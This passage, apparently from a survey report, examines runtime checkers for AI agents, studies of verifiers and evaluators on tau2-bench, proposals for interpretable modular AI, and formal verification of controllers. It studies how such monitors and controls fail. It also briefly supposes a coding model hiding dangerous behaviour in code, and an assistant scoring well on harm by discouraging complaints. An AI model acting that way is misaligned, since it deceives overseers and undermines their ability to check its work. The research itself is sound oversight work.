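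On 500 scenarios that He and Yu devised, the panel reduced the share of unsafe changes approved from 18.5% for a single model to 0.3%. This figure excludes the ambiguous scenarios, where judgement matters most. The vote added 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, whereas FORGE's rule checks on tau2-bench took under a millisecond.

Each panel member signs a record of its vote, its reasons and the exact proposal. An auditor can use these records to confirm that the panel voted and that the result met the required threshold. But a language model also writes the stated reasons, and they may not explain the vote. To check whether the judgement was right, the auditor needs independent evidence, such as a sample of decisions reviewed by people.

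### Errors in translating documents into rules

A company's terms are usually written in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formal rules. If the translation is wrong, the checker enforces the wrong rule and its records show no error. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a language model doing the translation may leave out a clause, add a rule that the document doesn't support or misstate a condition. They recommend checking, before the rules are used, that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule follows from a requirement. Software can also search for contradictory or redundant rules.

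Wang and colleagues measured how well a language model can write AgentSpec rules. They used OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time, and tested its rules mainly on cases it hadn't seen:

| Domain | Risky cases stopped by hand-written rules | Risky cases stopped by o1's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | over 90% | 87.26% |
| Robot arm | all | 95.56% |
| Driving | 8 of 8 scenarios | 5 of 8 scenarios |

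The figure for the robot is uncertain. The paper gives 95.56% both as the share of risky cases stopped and as the precision, which normally means the share of alarms that are correct. It also gives 70.96% as the recall, which normally means the share of risky cases stopped. The rules may therefore have missed about 4% of the risky cases or about 29%.

Some of the rules o1 wrote were too narrow. It reduced a ban on deleting important configuration files to a ban on deleting the files named as examples, and its version of a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. It turned a vague instruction to avoid pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe into a rule against all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. A reader could probably have caught these ones by comparing each rule with the sentence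 it came from.

The document may not have a single correct translation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people read 120 tau2-bench conversations and independently judged whether the agent had followed the company's rules. They agreed on 65% of the conversations. After meeting to settle on a common criterion, they agreed on 74%, though much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The conversations may have been harder than usual, since they included many on which automatic evaluators disagreed, but no translation could have matched both readers on all of them.

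### A test in which checks did not help

Im's main experiment tested two agent models on 90 tasks at four levels of checking, with three repetitions of each combination, for a total of 2,160 conversations with airline and shop customers. At the strictest level, a verifier examined each proposed change to the database. If the verifier rejected a change, the agent could revise it up to twice. If the verifier also rejected the second revision, the software blocked the change and ended the conversation.

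In 11.1% of conversations without checks, the agents made a change that the terms forbade. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop. Im found no statistically significant reduction at the strictest level. The shop results tended to get worse with the larger model, but this difference also wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The verifier was itself a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so this result is not evidence against rules like those of AgentSpec or FORGE. The software also gave the verifier only the first 800 characters of each recent message, and 59.4% of the tool results in the shop tasks were longer. In one conversation, the verifier repeatedly rejected a legitimate change because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950. Im traced this fault in two conversations and doesn't claim that it explains the overall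 result.

FORGE, which uses exact rules and a full record of events, improved the results on the same benchmark. But Palumbo and colleagues used newer agent models and a different selection of shop tasks, so the difference between the two studies can't be attributed to the type of checker alone. Im's results come from two customer-service settings and two models from the same family, and Im doesn't expect the exact figures to hold in other settings.

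The study also compared ways of evaluating an agent afterwards, including having a language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent had succeeded. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of conversations. An auditor therefore can't assume that a consistent judge is accurate.

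Another evaluator was a simple rule that checked whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one, then compared the two. Of the 120 conversations that people had labelled, 11 contained a forbidden change. The rule caught all of them, while the language model approved them all. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, approved six. When Im also gave it the company's terms, it caught all 11 but rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that were entirely correct.

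The rule's perfect score overstates how well it works, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task didn't call for one, which is exactly what the rule tests. People judged the agent's decision about the database to be wrong in 53 conversations, and the rule caught 24 of them. It missed most of the others because the agent was supposed to make a change but made the wrong one. A company using the rule would also have to specify in advance which types of request call for a change.

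### Records of the checks

For the bank transfer, a useful record would contain the proposed call with its arguments, the version of the rule, the value of each predicate and the data used to evaluate it, the decision, and any confirmation of the payment by the user. An auditor could then repeat the check and find, for example, that the list of family members was out of date. If a language model evaluated a predicate, the record also needs the model's version, exact input and answer, though a second run may still give a different result.

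FORGE can return a trace of the facts and rules behind a refusal. For the blocked email, the trace would lead back to the supplier's document and the secret file. Im's records also cover permitted actions. They show whether each check ran, was switched off or was never reached. A check counts as having run only if the record points to evidence, such as a specific tool call. The records also include every change to the database, even when all the checks were off. An auditor can therefore look for missed interventions, as with a complete Simplex log.

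An auditor can miss harm to a customer even with a complete list of checks. In one conversation that Im traced, the verifier rejected legitimate cancellation and return requests three times, the last two because its shortened input left out the customer's identity check. The agent then gave up. The software had blocked nothing, so the record showed a completed conversation. To find such cases, an auditor has to compare what customers asked for with what changed in the database.

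## Could a transparent program direct a general-purpose AI?

A checker such as FORGE can stop an agent from emailing a secret file, but the language model still works out how to do the task. Some researchers want readable parts to have a larger role in a general-purpose AI. They would break the network into pieces small enough to inspect, move its reasoning into ordinary code, or let it act only when a proof shows that the action is acceptable. Most of these proposals are essays with little or no experimental work.

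### Breaking a network into small pieces

The machine-learning engineer Helm-Burger, in *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, proposes rebuilding a large language model as a tree of small networks. He starts from the neural-backed trees of Wan and colleagues, but admits that replacing only the last layer leaves a large black box behind it. His fuller version changes the whole network:

1. Engineers copy a trained network's layers into a tree that sends inputs down its branches at random.
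2. They train it further, so that each branch specialises in certain inputs.
3. They label each branch with a summary of the text that reaches it, such as a word cloud.
4. They compress the information that passes between the pieces and make the pieces further down the tree smaller.

An engineer could then inspect one piece at a time and retrain or cut off a bad branch, such as one that handles abusive comments. Helm-Burger is fairly confident that the idea is worth exploring, but not that these details are the best.

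The size of the pieces comes from a rough estimate of what people can understand. Researchers had rebuilt by hand a part of an image network with about 50,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Helm-Burger thought 500,000 a reasonable estimate after a couple more years of progress. He then imagined a future model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cutting it into pieces of 500,000 would give

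3 × 10¹⁴ / (5 × 10⁵) = 6 × 10⁸

or 600 million pieces, which is far too many to analyse one by one. He therefore aimed for 500,000 pieces, which together hold

5 × 10⁵ × 5 × 10⁵ = 2.5 × 10¹¹

parameters. The model would first have to shrink by a factor of 1,200. He considers this plausible because he suspects that fairly simple concepts are enough to describe the world well, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

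Even after that reduction, inspecting 500,000 pieces would take one expert 2,000 years, assuming one day per piece and 250 working days a year. If each piece passes information to ten others, there are also five million connections to check.

Researchers have tested some of these assumptions, mostly indirectly. Helm-Burger suggested a good test of whether people understand a piece of a network. They would rebuild the piece, swap in the copy and check whether the whole network still performs about as well after more training. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, a more readable stand-in for a model's layers reached 59% token accuracy. If this means that it predicted the same next piece of text as the original 59% of the time, it was far from an adequate replacement. *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists posts that include negative results from Google DeepMind for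 sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can name. The team gave that research lower priority afterwards. Neither result rules out his tree, but both count against his assumption of steady progress.

Helm-Burger had planned to build the tree from GPT-2, a small early language model, but there seems to be no published test of that tree. His *Progress Report 1* instead describes training two very small language models and a plan to compress the information inside them, without results for the compression. In *Progress Report 6* (2022), he imagines a tool that shows whether a model is using, for example, its knowledge of science or a part that handles deception, and says that his own tools are far from that.

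### Moving the reasoning into code

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, has a similar aim but doesn't start from a trained network. Conjecture wants to combine simple components that reason roughly as people do, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." It calls any computation that nobody understands "Magic". Developers would use as little Magic as possible and record where it is, much as Rust programmers mark code that lacks the language's usual protection against memory errors.

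The components may still be neural networks if they behave as designed and have no hidden side effects. Conjecture also wants to keep the system's abilities within the human range, where people know from experience what can go wrong. It considers the approach promising and much safer than current methods, but admits it is slower. It withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful systems, so outsiders can't judge whether the plan would work. On its website, Conjecture now describes building AI by component and "using LLMs sparingly" to automate business workflows, but the description includes no measurements.

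In their April 2024 essay *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon propose that language models write the AI as a program. A powerful coding model, confined to a laboratory, would propose one change at a time. Other models and people would review each change, and automatic tests would check the parts separately. The program would then practise in a simulation, and only the audited version would be released from the laboratory. Small neural networks would handle narrow tasks, such as recognising objects, as long as ordinary code can't.

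They describe this as armchair reasoning, and consider their argument that it is feasible stronger than their argument that it is safe. They cite as one precedent Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But chess has exact rules and a clear result, so changes to a chess program are much easier to test than changes to a general assistant.

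Segerie and Gédéon also built a small prototype that recognises one class of flower, mostly daisies. Four networks, each with 960 parameters, detect petals, the central disk, leaves and stems with about 90% accuracy. A network with 25 parameters combines petals and disks into flower heads, and another of the same size gives the final answer. The whole system classified 76% of images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for an ordinary network with about 1,000 parameters. The modular design had three times the error rate of the ordinary network, with nearly four times as many parameters. The researchers also had to sort the pieces of each image by hand because language models were too unreliable at it.

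In a more encouraging result, the researchers replaced the petal network with one trained on slightly different data and saw no noticeable drop in accuracy. This suggests that the next network relied on whether there was a petal, not on quirks of the old petal network. The swap is the most direct test so far of this kind of modular design, but it covered only one part of a very small system. No larger prototype seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

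*Navigating AI Safety* (Ivliev, 2025) proposes a four-layer design called CCACS. A readable core contains formal versions of human reasoning methods, such as logic and problem-solving. Neural networks in another layer provide flexibility, and a layer between them and the core is supposed to keep whatever passes through understandable. The last layer looks for inconsistencies and checks the system against its goals.

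The layer in between has the hardest job, but the proposal doesn't explain how it would work, and there is no prototype of the design. If a network recommends a treatment, this layer would have to identify the network's reasons and turn them into steps the core can check. One reader objected that "robustly managing interpretability" was closer to a holy grail than a design specification. Ivliev presented the design for discussion and asked for harsh criticism. In a later comment, he called his longer version "naive/amateur" and said he had turned away from purely technical solutions.

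### Proving that an opaque system is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept that the AI itself may stay a black box. People would instead need to trust three other things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

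A shield with a model of a water tank and a rule against overflow has the same structure on a small scale. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this structure to much more capable systems. In one example, a self-driving car has a ranked set of rules, and a backup system guarantees a smaller set of essential ones. Monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and let the backup take over if they don't, as in Simplex.

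A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof of any length, and people can check that program, so they don't have to understand the AI or even the proof. They still have to judge whether the world model and the specification are right. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank a world model that experts have fully audited above a black-box simulator, and a formal specification above an instruction in English that a black box interprets.

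A small error in the world model can matter a great deal over time. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps. The real system then stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the system acts ten times a second, this guarantee falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes. A 99% guarantee over the same period requires an ε of about 1 in a million.

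Critics argue that nobody could model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This argument is weaker, because the AI's knowledge might exist only in a form that people can't read.

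They acknowledge this problem for models of human behaviour, where accuracy and readability may conflict. They propose a model that allows a range of behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. This keeps the model readable, but it can make the proof very restrictive. If the model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, a car may have to crawl past every pavement.

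The paper argues that the approach is promising and could plausibly provide strong guarantees, but that its difficulties are serious. It doesn't report building a general-purpose system of this kind.

### From checkable parts to a checkable whole

The proposals to divide an AI into readable components depend on an argument like this:

1. Each part is small enough for a person to check.
2. People can read what the parts pass to one another.
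3. Therefore, people can audit the whole.

Being small isn't enough to satisfy the first premise. The petal network has only 960 parameters, but a person who reads them still can't tell what it will count as a petal. In AXRP's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross measures understanding by proofs. A good explanation of how a network works should help someone write a shorter proof of how well it performs.

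The second premise can fail even if every connection has a clear name. In concept bottlenecks, a score labelled "is a 4" also carried information about other digits. The petal swap is some evidence that this can be avoided, but an auditor would have to run a similar test on every important connection.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose two online shops sell the same book. One program sets its price 1% below the other shop's price, and the other sets its price 10% above the first shop's. Both rules are readable and may make sense on their own. But each round of changes multiplies the price by

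0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089

After 30 rounds, a £20 book costs about £258. An auditor who checks each program separately finds no rule that raises prices without limit, because the increase comes from how the programs interact.

An auditor can find the problem in two programs by multiplying two numbers, but with 500,000 parts there may be far too many combinations to examine. Helm-Burger suggests arranging the parts so that information never flows in a circle, which would prevent this kind of feedback within a single calculation. Such feedback can still happen when the AI acts in the world and then observes the results, as the shops do.

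Engineers can sometimes build a safe system from safe parts by first stating the property the whole system must have, then working out what each part must contribute to it, as Mehmood and colleagues did for groups of robots. For a general-purpose AI, someone would have to work out these contributions for every property that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many AI components have no formal specification, and cite methods that try to infer what each component must guarantee to the others.

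The argument also fails if one opaque part does the difficult thinking. Consider a medical program with three lines:

1. Ask a language model for a diagnosis.
2. Reject the answer unless it is on a list of known diseases.
3. Show the answer to the doctor.

Anyone can read the whole program and the list. An auditor can confirm from them that the doctor will never see an invented disease, but not that the diagnosis is right. A hundred more readable lines for appointments and billing wouldn't change this. Similarly, an auditor who reads one of CaMeL's plans can't tell why the language model chose it.

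An auditor can tell what the readable part guarantees by imagining that the opaque part gives random answers. The medical program would still show only known diseases, but most of its diagnoses would be wrong. The safety proof for Simplex would still hold. Conjecture's record of Magic would help an auditor find the opaque parts, but the auditor would need other evidence about what those parts do.

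### Tasks that nobody can specify

A controller for a water tank needs only a few formulas, but defining what a general assistant must never do is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must not give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the person and on what happens later, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a black box.

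A simpler measure of harm may fail when an AI optimises for it. For example, if a company counts advice as harmless when no user complains, an assistant could score well by discouraging complaints. Learning the specification from people's choices has problems too, because different goals can explain the same choices and the learned specification is usually another black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI systems could help people write and criticise specifications. They also point to useful tasks with simpler requirements, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Sometimes it is easier to specify the whole system than its parts. For example, an engineer can define a collision without formally defining what the car's camera should recognise as a pedestrian.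 These are good reasons to start with narrow properties, but they don't provide a specification for open-ended work.

Conjecture tries to avoid the problem by keeping the AI close to human abilities, so that existing laws and institutions can deal with it. Commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* objected that this approach requires understanding why people are as safe as they are. They also pointed out that many copies could run together at high speed. Even if each copy stayed within the human range, the group might exceed it, and checking one copy wouldn't reveal this.

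### Capability and competition

If readable systems perform much worse, companies have little reason to use them. The drop in performance is often small on tables of data, but the flower prototype lost 16 percentage points on a simple image task. Segerie and Gédéon consider it an open question whether any modular, readable program can match AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go, or even GPT-2.

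They hope that coding models will make up for the slowness of human programmers. Progress since 2024 supports this part of their argument. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme plan from May 2026, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But the toolkit already existed as ordinary software, so the test doesn't show that a model can turn a skill known only from neural networks into readable code.

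The code would also be hard to review. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that a general system might need 100 million lines. One person reviewing 200 lines an hour for 1,600 hours a year would need about 300 years. They would therefore use language models for much of the review, but an auditor would then have to trust those models. They also assume, for now, that the coding model doesn't deliberately hide dangerous behaviour in the code. If it does, reviewers would have to find faults that a very capable model has tried to conceal.

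Competition makes a slower method harder to adopt. Some readers of *Cognitive Emulation* doubted that the method it proposes could be ready before more dangerous systems. One reader replied that a rival team had started sequencing the human genome years after the original project and finished at about the same time. But the rival team used a different technology, and Conjecture expects its own method to be slower. Helm-Burger thinks companies might accept a small loss of performance in return for lower risk, while Segerie and Gédéon call for an international agreement to keep powerful AIs inside laboratories. Ivliev abandoned his technical work because he concluded that competition would lead developers to reject even a good design.

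The largest practical effort, *Safeguarded AI*, has already changed course. This £59 million programme, run by the British government research agency ARIA and based on the ideas of Dalrymple and colleagues, was originally meant to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA stopped looking for a team to develop the machine-learning abilities this required. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to have many of these abilities soon anyway. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow.

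Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that the agency moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, and its 2026 call for proposals invited teams to verify security-critical components or attack them. Its results, due by the end of 2027, will therefore provide more evidence about particular pieces of software than about whether a readable program can direct a general-purpose AI. None of these changes shows that the mathematics fails, and better AI models may well make proofs easier to produce.

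## What has been formally verified, and under which assumptions?

Engineers have proved properties of systems much smaller than a general-purpose AI, such as the valve of a water tank, the paddle in a video game and the networks that advise a drone when to turn. Each proof is about a mathematical model of the system, and it applies to the real system only if the model matches it. A readable supervisor can make the proof much easier without making the model more accurate.

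### Why one decision is easy to check

A computer checks a single decision of a tree by going through the tree's endpoints one at a time, as it does for the tree that controls the van's speed. A tree with 385 endpoints takes 385 checks, and one twice as large takes about twice as many.

The same task is much harder for a neural network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which calculate

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

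A unit with a positive input is active and passes the input on unchanged. Any other unit is inactive and outputs 0. Once it is fixed which units are active, the network reduces to a weighted sum, which is easy to check. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proves that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

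Many individual cases are still manageable. Katz and colleagues use a toy network whose output always equals its input:

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Suppose the specification requires that the output is never negative when x is between 1 and 2. Two units can be active or inactive in four combinations, but for these inputs the first unit is always active and the second always inactive, so a solver has to check only one combination. The Reluplex algorithm uses this on a larger scale. It ignores the ReLU rule at first, calculates limits on each unit's input, and tries both possibilities only for units it can't settle in any other way.

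Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. These proofs cover the networks' advice but don't establish that two aircraft stay apart, which also depends on how the aircraft fly.

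The ACAS Xu networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the algorithm to convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider current tools adequate for realistic networks of the size used in control and perception, but not for whole foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. A small network can therefore pass a formal check even if nobody can interpret how it works.

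### Questions that are hard even for trees

An auditor may want to know more than whether a rule is ever broken. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare how hard it is to answer several questions about a model's decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan on the basis of yes-or-no facts about the applicant. "Fast" means that the computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size:

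| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts would have to change for the applicant to get the loan? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle the outcome, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still |
| How many of all possible applicants with these facts would get a loan? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

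A decision diagram generalizes a decision tree by allowing branches to merge. No fast general method is known for solving coNP-complete or #P-complete problems.

For a tree, a computer can answer the question in the first row by visiting every endpoint that grants a loan and counting how many of the applicant's facts contradict the path to it. To count successful applicants, it adds up the number that reach each of these endpoints. With ten yes-or-no facts, an endpoint three questions deep covers 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 possible applicants. Counting is hard with a linear model, even though anyone can read its weights, because the model doesn't sort applicants into groups like this.

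The most useful explanation for a refused applicant is often the smallest set of facts that settles the decision, but there is no fast general way to find that set from a decision diagram. Trees do have an advantage over networks, but it depends on the question being asked. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right measure of interpretability. Their results describe how that time grows in the worst case, so a computer may well check a tiny network faster than an enormous tree.

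### When decisions follow one another

A controller acts many times, and each action changes the state in which it acts next. The 769-node tree for Atari Pong has 385 endpoints, so one decision has 385 possible outcomes. Over three control steps, there are up to

385³ = 57,066,625

sequences of endpoints, and over ten steps about 7 × 10²⁵. An auditor who wants to know whether the paddle ever misses the ball has to deal with sequences, so the ease of checking one decision is of limited help.

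The smaller tree for toy Pong has 16 endpoints, which allows up to 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, sequences over 40 steps. Each check still took less than about five seconds, because most of these sequences can't occur when the ball and paddle move only a little in each step, and a solver can rule out large groups of them at once. But toy Pong's ball moves in straight lines. With friction, wind or a turning vehicle, the equations for even one step may be hard to solve.

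Induction, as used in the proofs for Simplex and shields, removes the need to check the sequences. Engineers look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break. With a suitable invariant, the Pong tree would need only 385 one-step checks, however long the game lasted, but finding that invariant is the hard part.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, shows how this works for a ball dropped from a height H. He writes the claim as

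A → [α]S

In words, if the assumptions A hold at the start, then S holds after every possible run of the system α. For the ball, S is the claim that its height x stays between 0 and H. The invariant is

2gx = 2gH − v² and x ≥ 0

where v is the ball's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The equation expresses the conservation of energy. The proof has three parts:

1. At the start, x = H and v = 0, so the equation holds.
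2. In flight, both sides change at the same rate, 2gv, so it continues to hold.
3. At a bounce, v becomes −v, which leaves v² unchanged.

Since v² is never negative, x can't exceed H, and the proof covers any number of bounces. It also includes the assumption that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, which is false for every real ball.

Platzer's group built the program KeYmaera X to carry out such proofs. To accept its proofs, people have to trust fewer than 2,000 lines of its code, plus any outside solver it uses for arithmetic. Engineers have used it to verify models of ground robots, railways and ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu.

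### How assumptions connect the parts

Engineers usually can't prove everything about a car in one model, so they split the proof using assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract, which states what the part assumes and what it guarantees if the assumption is true. Two contracts can be combined like this:

- Part 1 guarantees G₁ if A₁ holds.
- Part 2 guarantees G₂ if A₂ holds.
- If G₁ implies A₂, the two parts together guarantee G₂ whenever A₁ holds.

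For the car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, the contracts might be:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Clear weather | Overestimates the distance by at most 1.5 m |
| Brakes | Dry road, sound tyres | Slow the car by at least 5 m/s² |
| Monitor | Both guarantees above, and a new measurement every 0.1 s | Starts braking in time |

An engineer can prove the last contract with the braking argument for Simplex. The other two contracts rest on tests, and so does any conclusion about the real car. Suppose tests show that the sensor and the brakes each meet their contract in 99.9% of trips. Both contracts then hold together in at least 99.8% of trips, even if the failures aren't independent. With 100 such contracts, the same calculation guarantees only that all of them hold in at least 90% of trips.

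The parts also have to agree on what their data mean. If a sensor reports 141 feet and the monitor reads the number as metres, the monitor won't brake for an obstacle that is only 43 m away. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend that contracts specify the units, coordinates and uncertainty of each value, and how long it stays valid. They also want a part to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. With contracts, engineers who replace the sensor have to recheck only the sensor's own contract.

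Zheng and colleagues propose combining such contracts with tests and a Simplex monitor in systems that use foundation models. Their paper sets out an agenda and contains no new proofs. Its example, a neural emergency-braking controller verified together with a model of the car, comes from earlier work.

### Checking that the world still fits the model

Platzer points out that a proof about a model makes a real car safer only if the model describes that car. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this gap with a method that derives two checks from a verified model, along with a proof that the checks are correct. The first tests whether the controller's decision is among those the proof allows. The second tests whether the machine and its surroundings have changed as the model predicts. If a decision fails the first check, a fallback takes over, as in Simplex.

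An alarm shows that the proof no longer applies to the system, but it doesn't show that anything unsafe has happened. In the bouncing ball example, a ball dropped from 1 m hits the ground at about 4.4 m/s, and the model predicts that it leaves the ground at the same speed. If it leaves at 3.5 m/s, the check fails and raises an alarm, even though the ball will rise only about 0.6 m, which is below its original height. Engineers who want fewer alarms need a model that allows for the speed lost in the bounce.

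An alarm can also come too late. In the earlier wet-road example, the car brakes from 20 m/s at a gap of 42.8 m but slows at only 4 m/s². After 0.1 s, the model predicts a speed of 19.5 m/s and the sensors measure 19.6. ModelPlex could detect the difference immediately if the speed sensor were precise enough. By then, however, the car needs 48 m to stop and has less than 41 m. To prevent the crash, the system would have had to measure the road's grip earlier in the trip.

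The log of these checks gives an auditor evidence about the proof's assumptions. A complete Simplex log shows whether the monitor followed its rule, and a ModelPlex log also shows whether the car braked as the proof assumed. The ModelPlex log is less useful for detecting perception errors, which may look like ordinary measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can't fully measure their state.

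The proofs also assume numbers with unlimited precision, but a car's processor rounds them. Another tool, VeriPhy, converts the checks into machine code and proves that each conversion preserves safety. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, one proof program handles the safety of the model and another handles interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit for each rounded number. Together, these proofs connect the model to the running program, but showing that the model matches conditions on the road still requires measurements.

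### Neural certificates

When engineers can't find an invariant by hand, they can train a neural network to represent one. Such a network is a neural certificate. A common type is the barrier function, which assigns a number B to every state and has to meet three conditions:

1. B is at least 0 in every state where the system may start.
2. B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
3. While B is at least 0, the system's motion never carries it below 0.

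For the car, engineers can write such a function themselves: B = gap − v²/10. Full braking at 5 m/s² keeps B constant, so a car that starts with enough room to stop always has enough. For a machine with many variables, a formula like this may be very hard to find.

Nobody has to read a neural certificate to rely on it, because a solver can check the three conditions. The check is expensive, however, since it has to cover the whole range of states. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead check only the states that the system could reach soon. At each step, their monitor works as follows:

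1. It calculates every state that the system could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its controls.
2. If none of them is unsafe, it does nothing more.
3. Otherwise, it finds a point on the certificate's boundary, where B = 0, between the current state and an unsafe one.
4. Near that point, it identifies which ReLU units are active, so the certificate becomes a weighted sum and the conditions become simple inequalities.
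5. It checks this region and its neighbours, and triggers a fail-safe response if any condition fails.

The monitor needs a model of the system's motion and the limits of its controls, but not the inner workings of the controller.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor always warns in time if it looks far enough ahead and finishes every check before the next observation. Suppose a machine needs 2 s to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 s. The monitor has to look 2.2 s ahead to cover the 2 s stop, up to 0.1 s for the check, and the 0.1 s until the next result arrives.

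They tested the method on a simulated satellite that approaches another one. The state consists of three coordinates and three speeds, and the controller acts every 0.1 s. They compared their monitor with SEEV, a tool that checks the whole certificate in advance:

| Certificate network | Result of the advance check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Valid | 50 s |
| 4 layers of 8 units | Valid | 253 s |
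| 8 layers of 16 units | No result | Over 2 hours |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Invalid | 6 s |

The monitor's checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds a step, even when checking 20 s ahead. It found faults in the 8-layer certificate, which SEEV could neither verify nor refute. In 323 simulated flights, it raised an alarm in 5 when checking 4 s ahead and in 164 when checking 20 s ahead. At 20 s, the paper reports 142 flights without an alarm, which leaves 17 unaccounted for. An alarm means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, so it doesn't imply that the satellite would have left the safe region.

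The proof requires every check to finish within 0.1 s, which these average speeds, though encouraging, can't establish. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the certificate's boundary, where a late warning matters most. They also warn that a fail-safe response may not always come in time when the system is already close to leaving the certified region.

### Verifying only the easy decisions

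Another compromise is a routing hybrid, in which engineers verify some of the decisions and leave the rest to the network. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon train several small networks alongside a large one. The final answer is the maximum of all the networks' outputs, so the system outputs "yes" whenever any small network does. Brassart and Simon then convert the small networks into decision diagrams, for which many questions are fast to answer.

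With one small network, the verifiable part accounted for 75% of the "yes" answers on the Compas data about reoffending and 94% on the Adult census data. A solver could check these decisions, but the reported experiments don't include a proof of any particular property, such as that gender never affects the answer.

Such a proof would also establish the property only for applicants a small network approves, not for the whole system. Suppose a small network treats men and women alike and outputs "no" for two applicants who differ only in gender. Both then go to the large network, which may approve the man and refuse the woman. The large network also can't reverse a wrong "yes" from a small one.

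The time needed to convert a network rises steeply with the number of inputs. For networks with ten inner units, conversion took 0.18 s with 10 inputs, 102.5 s with 20 and 45 minutes with 25. The Adult dataset has 113 yes-or-no inputs, and Brassart and Simon give no conversion time for a network of that size. Accuracy also fell slightly on some datasets. On Adult, the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary network.

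### What the proofs cover

The table lists representative proofs. The last row is a network without a supervisor, for comparison:

| System | What was proved | Part covered | Main assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover (Phan and colleagues) | It never enters an unsafe state | Monitor and fallback controller | Motion model and distance readings are correct | 32 sensors |
| Water tank (Alshiekh and colleagues) | It never runs dry or overflows | Shield | Flows stay within the modelled limits | 602 states |
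| Toy Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | The player never loses | Repaired tree and ball | The ball moves as modelled | 31 nodes before the repair |
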